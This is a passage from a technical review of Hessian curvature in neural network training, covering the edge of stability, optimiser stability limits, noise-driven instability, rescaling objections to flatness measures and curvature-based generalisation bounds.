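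Batch normalisation rescales the inputs to each unit using their mean and spread over the current minibatch. Removing it from a network made the largest eigenvalue much larger relative to the others, and adding it to a network that lacked it had the opposite effect. The comparison uses ratios because the weights feeding a normalised unit can grow or shrink without changing its output, which changes the absolute curvature. Without batch normalisation, almost all of the gradient's squared length lay along the eigenvectors with the ten largest eigenvalues, and the gradient was nearly perpendicular to the line from the current weights to the final ones. Both effects were much weaker with batch normalisation.

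Another experiment kept batch normalisation but calculated the mean and spread from the whole dataset. The outliers returned and training became much slower, although the largest eigenvalue was about the same as with ordinary batch normalisation. The ratio between eigenvalues can therefore explain the slowdown, but the largest eigenvalue alone cannot. The experiment doesn't show that the outliers caused the slowdown, because the new statistics also change the gradients.

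### The edge of stability

The Hessian eigenvalues of a quadratic loss are constant, but those of a neural network's loss change during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues reported in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, tends to rise for as long as gradient descent is stable. They called this progressive sharpening and did not know why it happens.

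In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them at every step. At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to the limit of 200. The weights then began to swing along the top eigenvector, further each time, as the quadratic approximation predicts, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The loss then started falling again, with short rises along the way, whereas on a quadratic the swings would have kept growing. The sharpness stayed at or just above the limit during this regime, which is called the edge of stability.

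The limit keeps the sharpness from rising further. Cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run made the sharpness immediately start rising again, and it stopped at about 300.

Keeping the sharpness below the limit throughout training would be very slow. When a VGG network with batch normalisation was trained with steps small enough to follow the downhill path almost exactly, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228. A learning rate must be below 0.0009 to be stable at that peak, and at such a rate the network would need at least 16,622 steps to reach 99% training accuracy. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, it reached that accuracy in 329 steps.

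Meterez and colleagues list self-stabilisation as one explanation for why the swings stop growing. In self-stabilisation, third-order terms of the loss push the weights towards lower curvature. The loss x² + x²y² shows the mechanism. Its curvature in the x direction is 2(1 + y²). With a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20, which the curvature reaches at y = 3. Suppose gradient descent starts just beyond that, at x = 0.01 and y = 3.1, where the curvature is 21.2. It swings from side to side in x, and the swings grow to about 0.15 over 28 steps. The slope in the y direction is 2x²y, so the swings lower y whichever side x is on. The swings die away as y settles near 2.89, where the curvature is 18.7. The loss rises from 0.001 to about 0.23 and then falls to zero. This happens once in the example, but in a network progressive sharpening keeps bringing the curvature back to the limit.

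### Why Adam needs a rescaled Hessian

Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of that weight's gradient size. If P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, a step changes the error e to (I − ηP⁻¹H)e, so stability depends on the eigenvalues of the rescaled Hessian P⁻¹H. Suppose two weights that do not interact have curvatures of 100 and 1 and divisors of 10 and 0.1. Both rescaled curvatures are then 10. Plain gradient descent would need a learning rate small enough for the first weight, but Adam shrinks both errors at the same rate.

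Adam also uses momentum. It steps along an average m of past gradients, and updates this average to β₁m + (1 − β₁)g at each step, usually with β₁ = 0.9. At the stability limit, the error along an eigenvector alternates between s and −s, so the gradient alternates between λs and −λs. These opposing gradients mostly cancel in the average, which reaches only λs(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), or λs/19. The step must have length 2s to keep the alternation going, which puts the limit at

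λ = (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) = 38/η.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, first checked this with "frozen Adam", which keeps the divisors fixed. As expected, the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian rose to 38/η and levelled off. It also levelled off there with ordinary full-batch Adam, although the divisors change during training and the derivation no longer strictly applies. Some runs at extremely small learning rates, however, levelled off below the limit.

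The largest eigenvalue of the original Hessian mostly stopped rising under frozen Adam but usually kept rising under ordinary Adam, whose divisors adapt to the higher curvature. Comparing this eigenvalue with 2/η therefore does not show whether training with Adam is stable. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* found that a proxy for sharpness in OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, fell early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of it and a further stage of 50 billion tokens.

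### When noise sets the limit

With small batches, training can become unstable at learning rates far below the full-batch limit. Suppose a model has one weight, and the loss has its minimum at zero for every example. One example in a hundred has a curvature of 100 and the rest have none. The average curvature is 1, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to a learning rate of 2. With a batch size of 1, most steps do nothing, but one in a hundred multiplies the error by 1 − 100η, which is −99 at a learning rate of 1. For a batch of B random examples, the average squared error shrinks only if

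η < 2/(1 + 99/B).

| Batch size | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 1,024 | 1.82 |
| 2,048 | 1.91 |
| All examples | 2 |

When batches are small, doubling the batch size B doubles the largest stable learning rate η, so stability depends on the ratio η/B. When batches are large, stability depends almost entirely on η. Changing the learning rate alone cannot distinguish noise-driven instability from deterministic instability, since a high enough rate causes either. Doubling the learning rate and batch size together can distinguish them, because this has little effect on noise-driven instability but makes deterministic instability worse.

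Meterez and colleagues applied this test to their 150-million-weight language model. Starting from checkpoints at 10%, 50% and 100% of training, they trained on the quadratic model built from the Gauss-Newton term, with Adam's divisors frozen. They multiplied the original learning rate and batch size by factors from ¼ to 4, ran each combination with ten random orderings of the data, and counted a run as divergent if its loss reached 100. Any cutoff between 10 and 100,000 gave nearly the same results.

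At batch sizes of 1 and 64 sequences, the boundary between stable and unstable settings depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. At 1,024, the boundary was a fixed learning rate. Small-batch training was therefore near a noise-driven edge, and large-batch training was near the deterministic one. With a constant learning rate, the runs at 1,024 were near both edges. Halving the learning rate made every checkpoint stable, so none was more than a factor of two beyond the boundary. The grid was spaced in factors of two, so it cannot locate the boundary more precisely.

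The team had to leave out the 1% of sequences with the most extreme rescaled curvature. With those included, a single spike made nearly every setting diverge, partly because the frozen divisors stay tiny for rare tokens and almost inactive units even when these suddenly receive a large gradient. Because of this exclusion, the result describes the stability of training on typical text.

Some settings were stable but became unstable when the learning rate and batch size were both halved. The theory of average squared error rules this out, but the average can diverge even when typical runs settle down. Suppose each step multiplies the error by 0 or −2 with equal probability. After ten steps, the error is zero in all but one of every 1,024 runs. In that run it is 1,024 times its original size, so the average squared error has grown 1,024-fold.

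In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested over 3,000 checkpoints of language models with 43 million to 787 million weights, changing only the learning rate. Many checkpoints were at the edge of stability, but below a certain batch size the simulated runs stayed bounded at every learning rate they tried. Meterez and colleagues object that an earlier version of this work simulated at most 50 steps, which is very little text when batches are small. Runs that short can miss slow instabilities. An error that grows by 0.01% per step increases by only 0.5% in 50 steps, but more than a trillionfold in the roughly 293,000 steps that Meterez and colleagues' test allows at batch size 1. The later version still uses a fixed number of steps, so its small-batch result is weak evidence that training there is far from any edge.

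The two teams also report different amounts of negative curvature. Cai and colleagues found that, after learning-rate warm-up, the most negative eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one. In Meterez and colleagues' model, the negative eigenvalues were at least as large in magnitude as the positive ones at the two larger batch sizes. The teams used different Adam settings, and only Cai and colleagues used weight decay, which they count as part of the curvature. Nobody has yet tested whether these differences explain the conflicting results. Both teams removed negative curvature from their quadratic models before looking for an edge.

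When gradient descent on a one-weight quadratic uses the learning rate at which a step leaves the loss unchanged, successive steps also exactly reverse each other. Under a different optimiser, these two conditions at the edge of stability can occur separately. Muon, for example, replaces each weight matrix's gradient with a matrix that moves about equally far in all of the gradient's directions. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 130 million and 1 billion weights using Muon without momentum. They found that steps often left the loss almost unchanged on average without coming close to reversing each other. A suitably redefined sharpness still levelled off near its limit.

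### Does learning happen in the outlier directions?

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer found that soon after training begins, the gradient lies mostly in the subspace spanned by the eigenvectors with the largest, outlier eigenvalues, about one per class. They also found that this subspace changes slowly, and suggested that learning may happen in that subspace.

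The gradient can be large even when training is making little progress. Suppose the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the learning rate is 0.01, and the weights are still 10 away from the minimum in the flat direction. In the steep direction, minibatch noise of typical size 1 repeatedly pushes the weights about 0.01 away from the minimum.

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Distance | Slope | Loss |
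|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Flat | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The steep direction accounts for 99% of the gradient's squared length, but 99% of the loss comes from the flat direction. Movement in the steep direction keeps changing sign, so it makes no net progress. Restricting updates to that direction would therefore stop progress, while removing it from the updates would hardly change how fast the loss falls. Without noise, the error in the steep direction would vanish in one step, leaving the gradient entirely along the flat direction. Oscillations at the edge of stability have the same effect as noise because they also produce large gradients that cancel over time.

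Experiments on networks agree with this example. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) trained networks with SGD but kept only part of each update. The training loss stopped falling when updates were restricted to the top eigenvectors, but fell as it did under ordinary SGD when those eigenvectors were removed. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same when several machines train separate copies of a network and periodically average them. Removing the component along the top eigenvectors sometimes made training slightly faster. In *DOME*, Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues (2025) removed the directions in which minibatch gradients vary most, which they can estimate without the Hessian, and also saw little effect on training.

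The outlier directions still affect training, although these results count strongly against the claim that learning happens in them. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the part of the update along the top eigenvectors separately from the rest. Shrinking the part along them made training smoother, while changing the rest had a marked effect on speed. When the 2025 experiments removed the top eigenvectors from the beginning, training often diverged at larger learning rates, probably because swings along these eigenvectors hold the sharpness down, as they do for x² + x²y². An earlier experiment described in the 2021 paper supports this explanation, since blocking movement along the top eigenvector made the sharpness rise more than usual.

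In these experiments, "bulk" means everything outside the top few eigenvectors, including many directions with moderate eigenvalues, such as those in the mini-bulk Papyan found in image classifiers. The experiments show that learning continues without the largest outliers, but not that it happens in directions of near-zero curvature.

### How much loss remains in the tail

Meterez and colleagues found that when training of their language model stopped, considerable loss could still be removed along directions of low curvature. The removable loss per direction (0.005 and 0.5 in the example above) fell only slowly with rank i, as a power law with an exponent between −0.1 and −0.2 for the rescaled Gauss-Newton term and between −0.3 and −0.6 for the rescaled Hessian. If an exponent of −0.15 held for the first 10 million directions, the top 8,192, one for each token in the vocabulary, would contain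 about 0.2% of the removable loss across all 10 million. With an exponent of −0.45, they would contain 2%. Both figures are extrapolations, because the team fitted the exponents in the tail of the spectrum and the head may not follow them.

Training can take a long time to remove loss that is removable in principle. The Gauss-Newton eigenvalue at rank 10 million is about 83 times smaller than at rank 100,000, so gradient descent with fixed divisors needs about 83 times as many steps for the same relative improvement. Gradient noise also matters. In nearly all the team's best-tuned runs, the gap between the loss and its final value shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of tokens. Theory predicts this rate when progress is limited by averaging out gradient noise rather than by slow movement along flat directions.

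Many theoretical analyses of learning on power-law spectra assume that removable loss falls faster than 1/i, which keeps the total finite however many weights a model has. The measured exponents give a much slower decline, so the total depends on where the spectrum ends.

Flatness may slow training when weights have low precision. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WinQ*, trained a 1-billion-weight Llama model while rounding its weights to between 1 and 4 bits. After 80,000 steps, the largest eigenvalues had a magnitude of about 6 at 3 bits, 2 at 2 bits and less than 1 at 1 bit, and training was slower at lower precision. Periodically moving the stored weights part of the way towards their rounded values increased the largest eigenvalue by 84% in one test. Combined with added noise, these resets made training 1.5 to 4 times as fast. But the resets also bring the stored weights closer to the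 values the model uses, so the speed-up cannot be attributed to curvature alone. Larger eigenvalues would not by themselves speed up training if they all grew in proportion and the optimiser rescaled its steps to match.

### How training selects the final curvature

The sharpness of a trained network depends on its training as well as its architecture and data. The VGG network could pass through a sharpness of 2,228 with tiny steps, whereas a learning rate of 0.16 keeps it near 12.5. The learning rate does not predict the sharpness at which SGD settles, but the 2021 paper notes that larger learning rates and smaller batches both lead SGD to less sharp regions. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* traces this to noise along the top eigenvectors. In the loss x² + x²y², noise in x lowers y on average, as the swings do. Adam restrains the ordinary sharpness much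 less. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier report of a VGG network that was 40 times as sharp after training with an adaptive optimiser as after SGD.

The learning-rate schedule also affects the final sharpness, because most runs end with a low learning rate. Meterez and colleagues saw their models leave the edge and become sharper as the learning rate fell. In Cai and colleagues' runs, training sometimes returned to the edge after a cut in the learning rate, but after a large enough cut it did not return before the run ended. In that case, the final sharpness depends on how long training continued after the cut, and may be well below the limit set by the new learning rate.

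A lower learning rate does not always lead to higher sharpness. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the large eigenvalues of a ResNet-32 shrank considerably after the learning rate was cut and stayed smaller. They trained with minibatches, which the 2021 experiments did not use. If the cut let the network classify its training images more confidently, the cross-entropy loss could have flattened enough to outweigh progressive sharpening, but they did not test this.

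Stability limits constrain only the top of the spectrum. At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200, which is far too high to affect whether an eigenvalue is 0.001 or 0. In Meterez and colleagues' model, batch size changed the head of the spectrum but not the exponent of its tail. The choice of training method can therefore explain why one network has a sharpness of 12 and another 2,000, but not why most of their eigenvalues are close to zero.

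## Theory linking curvature to generalisation, and the rescaling objection

The generalisation gap is the expected loss on a new example from the same source as the training data, minus the training loss. A network generalises well if this gap is small, but it may still predict poorly. A network that ignores its input, for example, has almost no gap but a high loss on both training and new data. The Hessian describes only the training loss, so any link between curvature and the gap needs an argument.

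*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the usual intuition, in which the loss on new data is a randomly perturbed copy of the training loss. Suppose the copy has the same shape, but its minimum is shifted by a distance s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. At the trained weights, the loss on new data is then λs²/2 above its minimum, so the same shift raises the loss more in a direction of higher curvature.

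But the shift need not be the same in every direction. In linear regression with n examples and label noise of variance σ², the noise moves the minimum along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ > 0 by an average squared distance of σ²/(nλ). The minimum moves further in flat directions, but each direction adds the same expected loss, σ²/(2n). The total therefore depends on how many directions the data have to determine, and not on their curvature.

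### Flat minima and short descriptions

*Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) gives an early argument for flat minima based on the minimum description length principle, which favours models that can be described in few bits. Weights at a flat minimum take fewer bits to specify than weights at a sharp one, because they can be rounded more coarsely without raising the loss much.

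The Hessian's eigenvalues determine how precisely the weights must be specified. If the loss may rise by at most ε, the quadratic approximation allows an error of up to √(2ε/λ) along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, so specifying the weights along that direction takes ½ log₂ λ bits plus a constant. Dividing an eigenvalue by four saves one bit, and a direction with eigenvalue 0.001 takes about 8.3 fewer bits than one with eigenvalue 100.

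Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's algorithm looks for the largest axis-aligned box around the weights inside which the error stays tolerable. It does not compute eigenvalues. The estimated width of the box along each weight axis depends on the first derivatives of the outputs, as does the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton term.

The argument assumes that minima of the training error lie close to weights that also suit the full data, and that those weights need not be exact. Each weight must also have a limited range. Otherwise, the box becomes infinitely wide in any direction that does not affect the outputs, and the bit count falls to minus infinity.

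In one test, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained ten pairs of networks on 200 noisy points from two classes. The lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Ordinary training gave error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this minimum, and their method gave rates at most 0.25 points above it. However, their method also left only one hidden unit in use, so the test does not separate the effect of flatness from that of a smaller network.

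### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory turns a similar idea into a guarantee. It applies to a random network, whose weights are drawn afresh from a distribution Q for each prediction. A second distribution P, the prior, has to be fixed before anyone sees the training data. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a version that implies the following. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, every Q satisfies

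error on new data ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far the distribution Q departs from the prior P. As *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) explains, a wide Q barely raises the average training error near a flat minimum. A wide Q can also stay closer to P, which lowers the KL term.

Normal distributions show where the eigenvalues come in. Let P have variance τ² in every direction, centred on the starting weights. Let Q be centred on the trained weights, with variance sᵢ² along the i-th eigenvector, and let dᵢ be the distance between the two centres in that direction. Then

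KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σ [sᵢ²/τ² − 1 − ln(sᵢ²/τ²) + dᵢ²/τ²],

while the noise raises the training loss by about ½ Σ λᵢsᵢ². Minimising m times this rise plus the KL term gives

sᵢ² = τ²α/(λᵢ + α), where α = 1/(mτ²).

If λᵢ is far below α, the best Q is nearly as wide as the prior in that direction, which adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. If λᵢ is far above α, Q has to be narrow, and the direction adds about ½ ln(λᵢ/α) − ½ nats. The term in dᵢ does not depend on curvature.

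Dziugaite and Roy gave each weight its own variance and chose the variances by gradient descent on the bound, without using Hessian eigenvalues. On a two-class version of MNIST, their bounds on the error were between 16% and 22%. These are better than the roughly 50% error expected from guessing, but much looser than the bound of about 3% obtained from held-out data. They also apply only to a network whose weights are drawn at random from the resulting distribution, not to the trained network at its centre.

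### Effective dimension

At the best Q above, the rise in training loss is 1/(2m) times the sum

N_eff = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α).

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) calls this sum the effective dimension and credits it to David MacKay. Each eigenvalue far above α adds nearly 1 to the sum and each one far below α adds nearly 0, so the sum estimates how many directions the data have determined. In Bayesian linear regression, the data reduce the total variance of the weights by exactly N_eff times the prior variance. In linear regression with a squared penalty of strength α on the weights, the expected gap in half the squared error at the training inputs is σ²N_eff/n, where σ² is the noise variance.

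Suppose a network has a million weights, and its Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of 10 and the rest equal to 0.000001. At α = 0.01, each outlier contributes 0.999 to the effective dimension, for a total of about 100. Each bulk eigenvalue contributes only 0.0001, but there are nearly a million of them, so they also add about 100. The bulk therefore supplies about half of the effective dimension, although it adds only 1 to a trace of 1,001.

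| α | From the 100 outliers | From the bulk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 999 |

Maddox and colleagues compute only the leading eigenvalues, arguing that those near zero contribute little. In this example, at α = 0.01, omitting them would miss half the total. A long tail makes the shortfall larger. If the eigenvalues were 10, 10/2, 10/3 and so on, close to the power law that Meterez and colleagues measured for the Gauss-Newton term, a million of them would give an effective dimension of about 6,900. The 1,000 largest, which include every eigenvalue of at least α, would contribute only about 690.

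The bulk matters much less to the KL term. With 10,000 examples and a prior variance of 0.01, α is again 0.01. Excluding the distance term, the outliers add about 295 nats and the whole bulk about 0.0025. At 95% confidence, the bound then allows the error on new data to exceed the training error by up to 12 percentage points. But if training moves each weight by just 0.01, a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, the distance term adds 5,000 nats. The allowed gap rises to 52 points, so even a very flat minimum can have a useless bound if it is far from the centre of the prior.

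### One function, many curvatures

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, object that rescaling can change the curvature of a ReLU network without changing its predictions. The two-weight loss (ab − 1)²/2 shows the same effect. At any point on the valley ab = 1, its Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The larger eigenvalue, which measures sharpness, is 2 at a = b = 1, about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1, and about a million at a = 1,000, b = 0.001, although all three points represent the same function and generalise equally well.

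Multiplying some weights by c and dividing others by c turns the Hessian H into DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/c for the multiplied weights and c for the divided ones. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make the sharpness of any minimum with a non-zero Hessian as large as one likes. Excluding the largest few eigenvalues from the measure doesn't prevent this. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has k weights, rescaling can push at least r − k eigenvalues above any chosen value. Kühn and Rosenow's 460-weight network has 440 positive eigenvalues and 60 weights in its smaller layer, so rescaling can make at least 380 of its eigenvalues large, even though 377 of them start out tiny.

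Other measures of flatness have similar problems. The highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum depends on how the weights are scaled. Within 0.1 of a = b = 1, the loss reaches about 0.011, but within 0.1 of a = 10, b = 0.1, it reaches at least 0.5, because b can reach zero. The volume of the connected low-loss region is infinite at every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network in which neither layer is all zeros, so it cannot distinguish between these minima. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's boxes have a finite estimated volume, but rescaling a hidden unit changes it if the unit has different numbers of incoming and outgoing weights. For a unit with 20 incoming and three outgoing weights, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones reduces the number of bits needed to describe the weights by 17 without changing the function.

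An invertible linear change of coordinates, w = Cu, replaces the Hessian H with CᵀHC. By Sylvester's law of inertia, the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues stay the same, but their sizes can change. At a minimum where every eigenvalue is positive, a suitable C makes them all equal to 1. A nonlinear change of coordinates is guaranteed to preserve the number of eigenvalues of each sign only where the gradient is zero. For example, the loss L = w has no curvature, but substituting w = u² gives L = u², whose second derivative is 2.

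Effective dimension also depends on the coordinates, so Maddox and colleagues compare only models with the same parameterisation. This does not remove the problem, because the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) belong to the same parameterisation. A large eigenvalue contributes about 1 even if it grows further, but at α = 0.01, raising an eigenvalue from 0.000001 to 0.01 increases its contribution from 0.0001 to 0.5.

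PAC-Bayes bounds remain valid under rescaling because the theorem holds for every posterior Q at once. With a fixed prior P, however, the bounds can differ between rescaled networks that compute the same function, and one may choose the rescaling with the lowest bound. Dinh and colleagues point out that the KL divergence between Q and P does not depend on the coordinates if both distributions are transformed together.

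The objection shows that a sharp minimum can generalise well, but it does not show that training often produces badly unbalanced weights. For the two-weight loss, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts with a and b nearly equal cannot reach a = 10, b = 0.1. Sharpness along the valley also cannot fall below 2, because a² + b² is at least 2ab and ab = 1 there. Low sharpness therefore does restrict the function, even though high sharpness may just mean that the weights are unbalanced.

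### Measures designed to ignore rescaling

A simple remedy is to scale each disturbance to the weight it affects. If weight wᵢ receives random noise with standard deviation σ|wᵢ|, the expected rise in loss at a minimum is σ²/2 times Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian. Rescaling changes wᵢ² and Hᵢᵢ by reciprocal factors, so the sum stays the same, and it equals 2 everywhere on the valley ab = 1. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, which *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* cites as a scale-invariant measure, applies the same idea to the worst disturbance instead of the average one.

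*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead measures distance with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a step changes the predicted probabilities. This creates a difficulty for cross-entropy, because the Fisher matrix averaged over the training inputs equals the Gauss-Newton term of the Hessian. The curvature from that term, per unit of Fisher distance, is therefore the same in every direction that affects the predictions.

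Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, multiplies the curvature of a layer by the scale of its weights. For the last layer of a classifier and one example, Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, writes it as

κ = |h|² · Tr(WᵀP W), with P = diag(q) − qqᵀ.

Here h is the vector of inputs to the last layer, W is that layer's weight matrix and q is the vector of predicted probabilities. If h doubles and W halves, κ stays the same.

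Researchers often replace κ with a simpler upper bound, |W|²|h|²(1 − |q|²), where |W|² is the sum of the squared weights. Opazo shows that this proxy can change even if the predictions stay the same. Adding the same vector to every row of W, which shifts all the output scores equally, leaves κ unchanged but can make the proxy arbitrarily large. With two classes, h = 1 and weights of 0.5 and −0.5, both κ and the proxy are about 0.2. Adding 10 to both weights leaves κ at 0.2 and raises the proxy to 79.

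Such large shifts do not seem to arise on their own. In five normally trained image classifiers, the proxy was at most 12% higher than after subtracting the average row from W, and weight decay reduced the difference. But fixing one class's weights at zero, a standard convention, doubles the proxy on average compared with the centred version. Using the proxy as a training penalty can also make equivalent networks give different predictions. Opazo tested 45 pairs in which a shift had made the proxy 100 times larger for one network, and this happened in every pair after a single update. Subtracting the average row solves this problem, though in transformers trained on modular addition the corrected proxy was still over 100 times κ.

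Even κ changes if only one hidden unit is rescaled. Suppose two units each output 1 and contribute 1 to the trace, so κ is 2 × 2 = 4. Multiplying the first unit's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but κ becomes 101 × 1.01, or about 102.

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, measure how uneven a single layer's eigenvalues are. They divide each eigenvalue by the layer's trace and take the negative Rényi entropy of the results, which at order 2 is ln Σ (λᵢ/trace)². Rescaling the whole layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, which cancels in the division, but the factor does not cancel when only one unit is rescaled. For example, if two units have one eigenvalue of 1 each, rescaling one unit so that its eigenvalue becomes 100 changes the measure from −0.69 to −0.02. The measure also does not depend on overall curvature,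 so a layer scores the same whether its eigenvalues are all 1,000 or all 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues prove two generalisation bounds containing this entropy, but both depend on it only weakly. In the first, the entropy divided by the number of weights appears in an exponential. For a layer of 10,000 weights, going from the most uneven spectrum to a perfectly even one changes the exponential by less than 0.1% if the other constants stay fixed. In the second, with 50,000 examples, the same change lowers the bound by at most 0.7 percentage points.

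The table compares the effect of three changes that leave the network's predictions the same.

| Measure | Rescaling a whole layer | Rescaling one hidden unit | Shifting all output scores equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of zero eigenvalues | Same | Same | Same |
| Sharpness, trace, effective dimension | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ | Same | Same | Can change |
| Relative flatness, κ | Same | Can change | Same |
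| Simpler upper bound on κ | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Rényi sharpness of one layer | Same | Can change | Same |

The shift that makes the proxy fail does not affect ordinary sharpness. It adds a fixed vector to the weights and leaves the loss the same everywhere, so the Hessian is the same too.

### Minima that large steps can reach

The stability limit on sharpness, 2 divided by the learning rate, also restricts which functions gradient descent can settle on. For networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU units and squared loss, *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* proves that the learned function f satisfies

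∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ λ₁/2 − ½ + x_max√(2L).

λ₁ is the sharpness, L is the training loss, and the inputs lie between −x_max and x_max, with x_max at least 1. The learned function is made of straight pieces, so the integral adds up the changes in slope between them. The weight g is largest near the middle of the data and shrinks towards the edges.

Rescaling doesn't weaken this result, because the left side depends only on the function and the inputs. It limits how low the sharpness of any equivalent network can be, much as sharpness on the valley ab = 1 is always at least 2. The proof shows that the largest Gauss-Newton eigenvalue is at least 1 plus twice the integral, then bounds how much the residual term can reduce it.

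The inequality has no hidden constants, but it can be loose. With inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, g is about 0.14 at the centre. For a network that fits its data perfectly, the inequality then limits the total change in slope near the centre to about 700 at a learning rate of 0.01 and about 11 at a learning rate of 0.5.

When inputs are evenly spaced and labels are noisy, a network that fits every label must have sharpness at least proportional to n², where n is the number of examples. Fitting ten times as many examples would therefore require a learning rate about 100 times smaller, and a larger learning rate prevents the network from memorising the noise.

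The resulting generalisation bound shrinks as n^(−2/5), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as much data. If the training loss is also no higher than that of the true function, the squared distance from the true function shrinks as n^(−4/5). This is close to the best possible rate and faster than the n^(−2/3) limit for kernel methods. Both results omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they give rates but not usable error estimates. They assume the loss is twice differentiable at the solution and the outputs or weights are bounded. They cover only the interior of the data, for example the middle two thirds of evenly spread inputs.

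The guarantee becomes much weaker with more inputs. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) proves that the gap still shrinks for stable minima, but that the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which no better analysis can avoid. For solutions with small weights, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. A likely reason for the difference is that low sharpness only weakly constrains the function near the edge of the data. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99.99% of the volume lies in the outermost tenth of the radius.

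Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, study two-layer ReLU networks and find that flatness provably implies generalisation in some settings, but that in others some of the flattest models do not generalise. Algorithms that minimise sharpness also fail in some of these latter settings. In the rest they still find solutions that generalise, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

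### A bound for language models

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, return to counting bits. They round each weight to b bits and mix the model's predictions with a small amount of random guessing, which keeps the loss from becoming infinite. Their bound on the gap between this model's expected loss and the original model's training loss is

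c ln V + S√c + √(2c) + (rise in training loss from rounding), with c ≈ (N/D) b ln 2.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, V is the vocabulary size, and S measures how much the loss varies between tokens. For a vocabulary of 50,000, three bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, the total is about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound guarantees an expected loss below about 4 nats, compared with about 11 for random guessing. The bound is informative but loose, and it covers only new draws of each next token after the existing text, not new documents.

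The Hessian spectrum does not appear in the bounds that Finzi and colleagues evaluated on the Pythia models, which used a practical method to round weights to four bits. They use it to explain why larger models might need fewer bits per weight. In their argument, the number of bits depends mainly on

log₂(T/√(NQ)), where T = Σ √λᵢ

and Q is the rise in loss that rounding may cause. The number of bits falls as models grow only if T grows more slowly than √N.

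The evidence for that condition is weak. Finzi and colleagues conclude that T grows more slowly than N, which is not enough. They plot spectra from the 70-million-weight model, which do not show how T changes with model size. Their argument also requires a Hessian without negative eigenvalues, so they add the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue to every eigenvalue. This gives every near-zero eigenvalue a fixed positive value, so T grows in proportion to N unless the added amount shrinks as the model grows.

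T grows more slowly than √N only if the power-law exponent is greater than 1, and Meterez and colleagues measured exponents of 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton term and 0.65 for the Hessian. If those exponents held for the whole spectrum and the largest eigenvalue stayed the same, a model ten times as large would need about 0.07 more bits per weight using the Gauss-Newton exponent, or 0.6 more using the Hessian exponent. Larger models may still be easier to round, as other work with practical methods has found, but these exponents do not explain why.

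## Measured links between flatness and test performance

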